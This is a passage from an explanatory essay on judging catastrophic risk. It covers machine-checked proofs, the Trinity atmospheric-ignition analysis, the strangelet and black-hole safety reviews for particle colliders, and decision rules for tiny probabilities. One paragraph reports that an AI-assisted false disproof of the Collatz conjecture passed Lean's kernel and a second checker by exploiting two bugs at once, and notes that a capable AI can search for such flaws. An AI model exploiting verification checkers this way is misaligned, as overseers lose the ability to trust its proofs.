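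Shared assumptions remove most of this benefit. If a tenth of each argument's chance of failure comes from an assumption they share, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000, and the total risk is about one in ten million. The second argument then reduces the risk about tenfold instead of five-hundredfold. Eight more arguments that rest on the same assumption would barely reduce it further.

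Even these figures may be too favourable. If two good arguments from different starting points both turned out to be wrong, scientists would have reason to suspect that they understood the subject badly. The chance of catastrophe might then be well above one in a thousand.

Kelvin used separate arguments to set limits on the ages of the Earth and the Sun. The limits agreed, and England, Molnar and Richter have no doubt that this made him more confident, but both were wrong. Kelvin had chosen the assumptions for both arguments, including the assumption that there was no undiscovered source of energy, and his range for the Earth was so wide that agreement was a weak test.

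Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and approach the problem with different theories and models. Repeating a calculation will catch a wrong unit, but not a reaction missing from a model that both calculations use. If a method also predicts smaller and more common accidents, its users can check those predictions against the record. The paper also suggests that one team try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, and that the two criticize each other's work over several rounds. Ord and colleagues believe that such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely, but they offer no measurements to support this.

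### Machine-checked proof

Calculation errors are now much easier to remove, because a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq. A program called the kernel accepts each step of the proof only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45 per cent came with some Lean code. A sign error has since forced the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

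Long arguments used to take too much work to check by machine. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude wrote a complete machine-checked proof of that theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The first human proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

Engineers can apply the same technique to the safety of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, from each of 239 starting points, the program will finish without a crash or a memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. No amount of testing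 could establish this, since the next input might cause a crash even after 100 million harmless ones.

In the invented example with a 1.1 per cent chance of a flaw, a perfect check of the calculations would reduce that chance to about 0.11 per cent. Checking the calculations again would not reduce it further, because any remaining flaw would be in the theory or the model.

The software proofs also depend on a model of a simplified computer, with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of how the Linux operating system behaves. If a real machine behaves differently, the guarantee may not hold. The proofs also don't exclude other kinds of bug. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should stop talking about "formally verified software" and always name the properties that have been proved. Readers still have to trust the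 definitions, the model of the machine and the program that checks the proof.

An experiment in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows the strength and limits of such proofs. An AI agent attacked a file-compression program whose core other agents had proved correct in Lean. In more than 105 million test runs, it found no memory errors in the program's own code. It did find two bugs, each of which a 156-byte file could trigger. One was in a part that nobody had tried to prove correct, and the other was in the underlying Lean software, which the proofs assume is correct.

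The checkers themselves can fail. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, recounts how in July 2026 Lean accepted a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. A week-old version of nanoda, a checker written separately by another programmer, accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmer had adapted that part from Lean's code.

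This case also shows the danger of multiplying the failure rates of independent checks, which assumes that two flaws line up only by chance. The false proof exploited both bugs at once, and a capable AI can search for such combinations. The Lean developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report. Lean now comes with four extra kernels, and users can run a proof through all of them (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

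Mistakes can also arise when someone translates an ordinary written argument into formal language. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI can change the meaning in translation and produce a valid proof of something slightly different. They found that OpenAI's machine-checked proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Even if the checked proof is correct, it does not show that the written one is correct, and officials reviewing a safety case would probably read the written one.

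A proof assistant would have found no error in Kelvin's calculation of the age of the Earth, because the mistake was in his assumptions. Perry told readers of *Nature* that it was "hopeless to expect that Lord Kelvin should have made an error in calculation", and examined the assumptions instead. A proof assistant would also have accepted a formal proof of the Castle Bravo yield that left out the contribution of lithium-7.

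Many claims about AI cannot yet be stated precisely enough to prove. Unlike "This program never crashes on a file under 64 megabytes", the claim "This chatbot will not help a beginner make a weapon" has no exact meaning, because it depends on what beginners know, what they ask and what they can do with the answer. Engineers could prove that the software around the chatbot never lets a message skip the safety filter, but they would still have to test whether the filter recognises dangerous messages.

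## Two cases in which physicists argued that catastrophe was impossible

Before the first atomic test, and again before two large particle colliders started up, physicists had to argue that an experiment could not destroy the world. Their arguments and the objections survive in writing, so readers can check how much of each argument rested on well-established physics and how much on untested assumptions.

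### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy if they hit each other hard enough to fuse. If an explosion started this reaction, the heat from fusion might start it in the next layer of air, and so on around the world.

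Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described what followed in a 1991 interview, which Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it a "terrible possibility" and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Bethe meanwhile calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei would overcome their electrical repulsion and react, and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton, however, wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments to be sure, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

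Nobody had done those experiments by 16 July 1945, when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in New Mexico. Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not yet rule out ignition, because no one had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the atmosphere would not ignite, and had worried only that a part he had helped design would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire.

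Bethe could be certain despite the missing data because physicists already understood the electrical repulsion between nuclei very well, and this repulsion made the reaction so unlikely at the temperatures they expected. They did not know how often nitrogen nuclei react once they touch. That October, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because their conclusions in July had needed longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to show that hydrogen bombs would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier.

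### Energy lost against energy gained

Bethe recalled that Emil Konopinski, a physicist working with Teller, had settled the question before the test. The detailed report that historians usually cite dates from August 1946, a year after the test. In that report, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller asked whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy by radiation.

When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release up to 17.7 million electron volts. The fragments fly off and heat the nuclei around them. But some of the energy passes to electrons, which give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air lets these X-rays through, so their energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The three physicists compared the two rates in what they called the safety factor:

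safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor is above 1, hot air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction dies out.

They chose the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure. In one version of the calculation, they even ignored the repulsion that usually keeps nitrogen nuclei apart. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter and fell below 3 at around 10 million electron volts (more than 100 billion degrees).

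Wiescher and Langanke explain that nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, so a bomb could not produce the temperature at which the margin is so thin. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that a bomb would have to fission about 1,500 tonnes of material completely, and put all the energy into the air, to reach that temperature in even the smallest volume that could sustain the reaction. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

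For much larger bombs, they relied on another effect. In a large enough volume of hot air, escaping X-rays hit electrons and carry off still more energy. The report's summary, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that this "will make a chain reaction in air impossible". Wiescher and Langanke omit that sentence when they quote the summary, which gives the impression that the report had not ruled out the danger for hydrogen bombs.

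The end of the report is less confident than its summary. The three physicists had excluded one mechanism, on generous assumptions, but Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in some more complicated way. They also thought further work was highly desirable because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

### What later work added

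In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly why anyone wanted the figures. Wiescher and Langanke report that fusion was less likely than the 1946 calculation had assumed, so the margin of safety was larger than calculated.

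In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite a fusion reaction in the oceans. They found that seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses more easily, as it has, and that igniting it would then take a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

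Konopinski, Marvin and Teller overlooked a reaction with nitrogen that did take place. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn nitrogen into carbon-14. Cosmic rays also make it, but Wiescher and Langanke note that weapons tests had doubled its share of the carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. Plants took it up, and some of it is still in people's bodies. The omission does not weaken the report's conclusion, because this reaction does not affect whether air can burn. But the three physicists had studied what a bomb does to nitrogen more carefully than anyone else, and they still missed one of its worldwide effects because they were looking for reactions that could ignite the air.

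### "Three in one million"

People who retell this story often say that the scientists calculated a three in a million chance of destroying the world and went ahead. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959, after talking to Compton. In a passage quoted by Inside Science, Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

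Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and no result from which one could be derived. In 1976 Bethe blamed Buck for the figure, saying he had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Bethe blamed a different person each time, but he did not attribute the figure to a calculation in either account.

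Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected the article. In that case the figure is evidence of how much risk Compton would have accepted, not of how large the risk was. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton also told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test.

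### Strange matter

In 1999 Brookhaven was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A *Sunday Times* headline read "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues focused mainly on strange matter.

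Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called up quarks and down quarks. Strange matter would also contain a third type, strange quarks, and some theorists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. Nobody has ever found any. People feared that a collision would create a negatively charged strangelet, a tiny lump of strange matter. The strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process until it had consumed the Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel nuclei.

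For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make one. Jaffe and colleagues considered all four conditions unlikely. Strangelets would be cold and dense, but the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like "producing an ice cube in a furnace". Under a model that they considered very generous, about one in 10<sup>46</sup> collisions would produce a dangerous strangelet of a typical size. They expected the collider to produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years.

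### The cosmic-ray argument

The committee also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. One argument is based on the cosmic rays that hit the Moon.

1. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron, and the Moon has iron in its soil and no atmosphere to protect it. In five billion years, about 10<sup>28</sup> collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator.
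2. If any of these had produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest, the Moon would have turned into strange matter. It has not.
3. Many strangelets would have broken up first. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so the products fly on into the ground, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave a strangelet almost at rest. To allow for this, the committee counted only one collision in a million, which leaves 10<sup>22</sup>.
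4. The chance of a dangerous strangelet is therefore at most about one in 10<sup>22</sup> per collision. Multiplying by the collider's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions gives an upper bound of 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, or 2 in 100 billion, for the whole ten years.

This bound assumes that iron collisions at a lower energy are a fair substitute for gold collisions at Brookhaven's energy. The closer the required match, the fewer natural collisions qualify.

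| Lunar collisions that count as similar enough | Upper bound on catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron hitting iron, lower energy | 2 in 100 billion |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, lower energy | 2 in a million |
| Iron hitting iron, Brookhaven's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Nuclei as heavy as gold hitting iron, Brookhaven's energy | 1 (no limit at all) |

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent adds that none of the lunar bounds holds if strangelets form only in collisions between two gold-sized nuclei.

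In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, a group at CERN, made the worst-case assumption that no strangelet would survive on the Moon. They therefore considered space, where two cosmic rays sometimes collide nearly head-on. A strangelet from such a collision would drift until a newly forming star swept it up, and would then convert the star in an explosion like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. From this rate, the group derived an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk of catastrophe over the collider's ten years.

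That bound fails if strangelets decay after a small fraction of a second. A short-lived strangelet could still start a runaway reaction in a collider, where matter surrounds it, but in space it would decay long before it reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues call this possibility "highly contrived" but concede that observation alone does not provide a fully satisfactory limit.

### How small is small enough?

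Both groups at first presented their bounds as enough to show that the collider was safe. Kent objected that some of the bounds were not small. The first version of the Brookhaven report included a bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, and described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

In a 2015 note, Kent suggests how four experienced physicists could have written this. On their most cautious assumptions, if the collider was almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 of them on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving that would have been *e*<sup>−10,000</sup>, which is practically zero. But if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, cosmic rays would have made only about one on the Moon, which would then have had a 37 per cent chance (*e*<sup>−1</sup>) of surviving. The Moon's survival is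 therefore overwhelming evidence against a near-certain disaster, but hardly any evidence against a 1 in 10,000 chance of one.

The CERN group made a similar slip when they wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. If the risk equalled their upper bound of 2 in 100 million per decade, the Earth would have about a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed in that time.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks, refined their calculations, and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what upper limit was acceptable. But as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the collider based partly on the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

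Kent's point that the CERN group's bound allows 120 expected deaths was only the start of his case. He also asked how low the bound would have to be to match the rules for another hazard. Britain's radiation protection board expected operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent took five as his example. That gives

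0.000001 × 5 = 0.000005 expected deaths a year

If a catastrophe would kill all six billion people then alive, the same expected loss allows a yearly chance of about 10<sup>−15</sup>. The CERN group's bound works out at 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> a year, two million times as high. If humanity could otherwise last another billion years at about its present size, a catastrophe would also prevent about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives. Counting those lives, Kent arrived at a limit of 10<sup>−22</sup> a year.

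Radiation rules are strict, so a critic could reply that they are the wrong standard. Kent partly accepts another objection, that his figures leave out the benefits of the research. Officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answers that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

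Kent showed that the bounds on the risk were not enough by themselves to establish that the collider was safe. But even by his standard, nobody had shown that it was dangerous, because the figures are only upper bounds.

### Evidence that only survivors can collect

Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that survivorship bias affects the cosmic-ray argument. Even if cosmic rays destroyed a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few surviving observers would look back on a long history without a disaster. The Earth's survival is therefore poor evidence that such disasters are rare.

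This matters less for strangelets and black holes, because people on Earth could probably tell if one had destroyed Mars or a distant star, but it matters a great deal for vacuum decay. In that scenario, empty space is not in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision tips it into a more stable one. The change spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches, so nobody could see it happen somewhere else. Jaffe and colleagues had put the chance of this below 2 × 10<sup>−36</sup>, because about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable natural collisions had done no harm. That calculation uses our survival as evidence, even though nobody could have observed the opposite outcome.

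Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement argument based on when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached their part of space. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that a given place suffers such a catastrophe less than once in a billion years. They then used the Brookhaven report's estimate that nature would trigger disasters at least 1,000 times as often as a collider to put the risk from colliders below 10<sup>−12</sup> a year.

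Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the date a planet formed gives no information about dangers that can strike only after it has formed. A planet that formed late faces the same yearly risk from strangelets or asteroids as one that formed early. He is right about those dangers, but vacuum decay would also destroy a region before its planets formed. In the version of their paper dated 18 December 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's late formation only in their argument about vacuum decay, and they thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version.

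His other objection is harder to answer. On the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions, nature's margin over the collider is only a factor of 10, not 1,000, which would raise the bound to 10<sup>−10</sup> a year. Kent also disputes that 10<sup>−12</sup> is "reassuringly small", because it is a thousand times his own standard.

### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, raised a different worry: if space has extra dimensions, its collisions might create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has seen. Two physicists then suggested using the collider to test that prediction, and critics asked why anyone should rely on a prediction that still needed testing for safety assurance.

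In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a study with several layers of argument. Ord and colleagues describe each layer as needed only if the ones before it fail.

- Tiny black holes should decay quickly, and several different physical theories imply this.
- If they did not decay, they should also be unable to shed electric charge. Planets and stars would then have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, and those planets and stars are still there.
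- If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would slowly swallow matter. Either they would need longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are so dense that they would catch the black holes cosmic rays create, yet astronomers see very old ones.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". Ord and colleagues thought this design much stronger than a single argument, but not strong enough to settle the question. When they calculated the risk from this machine, they found no plausible set of numbers that kept the risk acceptable without substantial further argument, and they wanted experts from outside physics to help supply that argument.

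### Whether theory was enough

Jaffe and colleagues answer that known physics rules out a disaster even without evidence from the Moon or the stars. For a disaster to happen, several independent theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong. They also point out that a critic who may assume anything can defeat any bound, and that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. If strangelets decay within a second, for example, supernovae provide no evidence about them, but that is no reason to think that a collider will make one.

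This is a good reply to the worry about flawed arguments, because people would still have strong theoretical reasons to expect no disaster if the cosmic-ray argument failed. But Jaffe and colleagues admit that physicists cannot use the theory to predict complicated phenomena precisely, and that they trust it only where it leaves a margin of many orders of magnitude. Dar and colleagues write that physicists do not understand quarks well enough to say with confidence whether strangelets are stable. Theory therefore makes the disaster very implausible but does not quite rule out every step towards it. The argument that the atmosphere would not ignite was firmer, because it relied on forces that physicists had already measured and on a simple comparison of two rates.

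### Who judged the risk

| | First atomic test | Brookhaven collider | Large Hadron Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assessed it | Physicists on the bomb project | Four physicists whom the laboratory's director chose, and a group at CERN | Particle physicists |
| When | From 1942, with the full report a year after the test | 1999, when the machine was nearly ready | 2008 for the black-hole study, 17 years after CERN decided to build |
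| What stopping would have cost them | A weapon in wartime | New results in their own field | New results in their own field |
| Limit set beforehand | Perhaps Compton's three in a million | None | None |

In every case, the assessors belonged to the profession that wanted to go ahead. They and their families would have died with everyone else, so there is no need to suspect them of knowingly risking a catastrophe. A stake in the result is more likely to affect which assumptions seem reasonable to people and how hard they look for mistakes in an argument whose conclusion they like. This bias may be impossible to avoid completely. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, observes that every potential expert witness on the Large Hadron Collider had something at stake, either a career in science or a fear of being killed by a black hole.

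Outsiders had little chance to check the decision. CERN has immunity from legal proceedings in its host countries, and in 2008 a federal court in Hawaii ruled that it lacked jurisdiction and dismissed a lawsuit against CERN's collider. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, finds that American law lets government agencies decide for themselves whether their own experiments are safe enough. US regulators often step in, though, when a private company's product has a one in a million chance of killing one person. By 2016 Brookhaven had upgraded its collider and extended the programme without a new safety assessment.

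Physicists at Brookhaven calculated a bound and then called it comfortable. If someone had set a limit on acceptable risk before the calculation, nobody could have called 1 in 10,000 comfortable without explaining why the limit was so high.

### The years since

The atmosphere has not caught fire, and neither collider has destroyed the Earth. This is much better evidence about the risk from bombs than about the risk from colliders. Whether air ignites depends on how hot and dense it gets, and the same conditions should give the same result every time. The Tsar Bomba was about 2,500 times as powerful as the Trinity bomb, so its explosion showed that ordinary air has a wide margin of safety.

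Each collision would have some chance of making a strangelet. By the rule of three, a long run of harmless collisions is consistent with a risk so high that another run of the same length would have a 95 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If a collider had destroyed the Earth quickly, nobody would be here to record it, and some of the other imagined disasters would take years or decades to become noticeable.

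A safe outcome does not show that it was right to go ahead on the evidence available at the time. A driver can run a red light without checking for traffic and still hit nobody.

The Oak Ridge measurements are better evidence than survival, because they could have revealed a danger while people were still alive to act on it. Kent suggested a similar approach for Brookhaven, with more theoretical work and perhaps cautious preliminary experiments to test the new physics before the collider ran at full power. He thought this could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal.

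## Weighing very small probabilities against very large losses

The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN calculated upper bounds on the probability of catastrophe but had no rule for acting on them. Even if the people responsible for a technology agree on a probability, after allowing for mistakes in the argument behind it, they still have to decide how much to spend or give up to make the catastrophe less likely.

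### The break-even probability

Take a precaution that costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a loss *L*. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution lowers the expected loss by *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth taking when this saving exceeds the cost, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*rL*)

For example, a government could spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the risk of a $10 trillion disaster. It should pay if it thinks the probability of the disaster is greater than 1 billion ÷ (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

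The government only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 in 5,000. If an upper bound on the probability is below that threshold, the measure costs more than it is worth. A higher upper bound doesn't show whether the measure is worth its cost, because the true probability could still be on either side of the threshold.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Threshold probability |
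|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5,000 |
| The loss is $1 trillion | 1 in 500 |
| The loss is everyone alive, at $5 million each | About 1 in 20 million |
| The measure removes 1 per cent of the risk, not half | 1 in 100 |
| The measure removes 0.1 per cent of the risk | 1 in 10 |
| The measure also gives up $99 billion of benefits | 1 in 50 |

The value of $5 million a life comes from Johnson, who multiplied it by the world's population to find what society would lose if a collider destroyed the Earth. With today's 8.2 billion people, the loss would be $41 quadrillion. The American judge Richard Posner had valued lives differently when the probability of losing them was very small. Johnson objects that a life is worth the same however likely someone is to lose it, and that the probability already enters the rule as *p*.

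People argue most about the probability *p* and the loss *L*, but *r*, the share of the risk that a measure would remove, is often the least certain of the three. Engineers can work out how much a sea wall reduces the risk of a flood, but nobody has measured how much an AI safety programme reduces the risk of extinction. Anyone who sets a budget by multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of lives at stake has assumed that the money would remove the whole risk.

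*C* should include the benefits lost because of the precaution. A ban may cost a regulator very little to enforce, but society loses whatever benefits the technology would have brought. If the precaution is a delay, only the benefits lost during the delay count.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

If we weigh a possible loss by multiplying its size by its probability, a one in a billion chance of losing a trillion lives is exactly as bad as losing a thousand lives for certain. Many people who accept this method in ordinary cases stop trusting it when the probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous.

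"Pascal's Mugging", a short 2009 paper by Bostrom, illustrates the problem. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a huge reward. Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness justified belief in God, doesn't believe the mugger but admits there is some chance he will keep his promise. The mugger keeps raising his offer until the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet's contents, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

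Pascal could reply, as with the dropped pencil, that some stranger is just as likely to reward him for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel. But if the mugger's promise makes a reward for paying even slightly more likely than a reward for refusing, a large enough offer will still justify paying.

In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that a gamble on it is better than the certain benefit. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research that has a minute chance of letting infinitely many happy minds live in the far future. Even if that chance were one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the research would have the higher expected value.

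Wilkinson intuitively rejects this, but he doesn't trust his intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

He also has a positive argument, which Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* presents in a simpler form. For example, a charity can either save one person for certain or draw one of 100 tickets, two of which would each save 99 people while the other 98 would save nobody. On a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect, the number of survivors of some disaster happens to depend on the same draw. If either winning ticket comes up, nobody there survives. Each of the other tickets leaves a different number of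 survivors, from 1 to 98.

With the certain rescue, the 100 equally likely totals of people saved on both planets are 1, 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 99. With the gamble, they are 1, 2, 3, and so on up to 99, with 99 appearing twice. The lists are the same except that the first has an extra 1 where the second has an extra 99, so the gamble is clearly better overall. If events on a planet we can't affect should make no difference to what we do here, the gamble must also be better on Earth alone. The same argument works for a gamble with two winning tickets in a trillion and a prize of almost a trillion lives.

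Critics have a similar argument against fanaticism. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the number of lives saved doubles with every toss. The expected number of lives saved is infinite, so a fanatic prefers a fresh game to any result a game could actually have. Kosonen shows that someone can exploit this. A fanatic who owns a slightly better version of the game will see its result and then pay $100 to swap that result for a fresh game. A fanatic who foresees this will pay $50 in advance to prevent the swap, even though keeping the result was already free. This objection needs a game with no upper limit on its prizes, and Kosonen considers the debate unresolved.

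### Every rule has an unwelcome consequence

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every way of avoiding the problem has a serious drawback. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 0.999 probability of working. This seems a good trade. He keeps making offers, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years that has a less than one in 10<sup>21</sup> chance of working, and dies that night when it fails.

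Any way of judging these trades has at least one of three consequences.

- A *reckless* rule accepts every trade and ends up swapping a sure thing for almost certain death. This is fanaticism under another name.
- A *timid* rule refuses at some point, although the prize is vastly larger and the probability hardly any lower.
- A *non-transitive* rule approves of each trade but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. It has to give up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

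Beckstead and Thomas examine what people commit themselves to by accepting timidity, which sounds like common sense. Suppose that a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the machine so that it saves 10,000 when it works and 999 when it fails, which happens 1 per cent of the time. That is surely an improvement. The next version has the same failure rate, but saves 100,000 when it works and 998 when it fails. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves an unimaginable number of people when it works and none when it fails, so the chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Under a timid rule, this final machine may be no better than the original, in which case at least one of the modifications must not count as an improvement.

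The most natural reason for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so beyond some point extra happy years hardly matter. Beckstead and Thomas find a limit on how bad things can get even less plausible, because an additional life of suffering seems no less bad when others are already suffering.

Their result is a serious problem for theories of value, but it matters less for decisions about catastrophes than people often assume. The paradox needs stakes that can grow without limit, and the present population is finite. If everyone alive is valued at $41 quadrillion in total, removing a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of extinction is worth less than a cent. Using Kent's figure of 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, the expected loss is still only a thousandth of one life. Multiplying probability by loss is therefore enough to dismiss such a remote risk, unless the future could contain vastly more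 people than Kent supposed.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to escape fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the idea and would apply it however much is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith made a similar proposal in 2014. Wilkinson notes, however, that when the number of outcomes is finite, Smith's preferred version sets the threshold below the probability of the least likely one, so it ignores none of them. Smith's version therefore deals with endless coin-tossing games but would not stop Pascal from handing over his wallet.

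The main objection to ignoring very small probabilities is that people can divide a large risk into pieces that are each small enough to ignore. If a thousand ventures each have an independent one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them causes one is about one in a thousand. If each venture's regulator ignores any risk of one in a million or less, all thousand go ahead and nobody considers the combined risk.

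*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2020) takes this objection further ("de minimis" is the legal term for something too small to matter). Suppose a chemical gives each of 20 million people a one in two million chance of dying. Each person's risk is below one in a million, but about ten people will die, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in 10,000. A rule applied to one person or one village at a time would ignore deaths that are practically certain.

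Defenders of the threshold can answer that it should apply to the total risk. But a regulator would then have to add up the risks from this chemical, every other chemical, and those that companies will introduce later. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that nobody can do this. Trying to would also defeat one purpose of the threshold, which was to save people from analysing small risks.

Whether an outcome falls below the threshold also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. If ten million people each hold one ticket in a lottery that will kill the holder of the ticket drawn, each person's death has a probability of one in ten million, but someone is certain to die. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that defenders of discounting need a procedure for recognising such cases, and that one kind of procedure brings the fanatical conclusions back.

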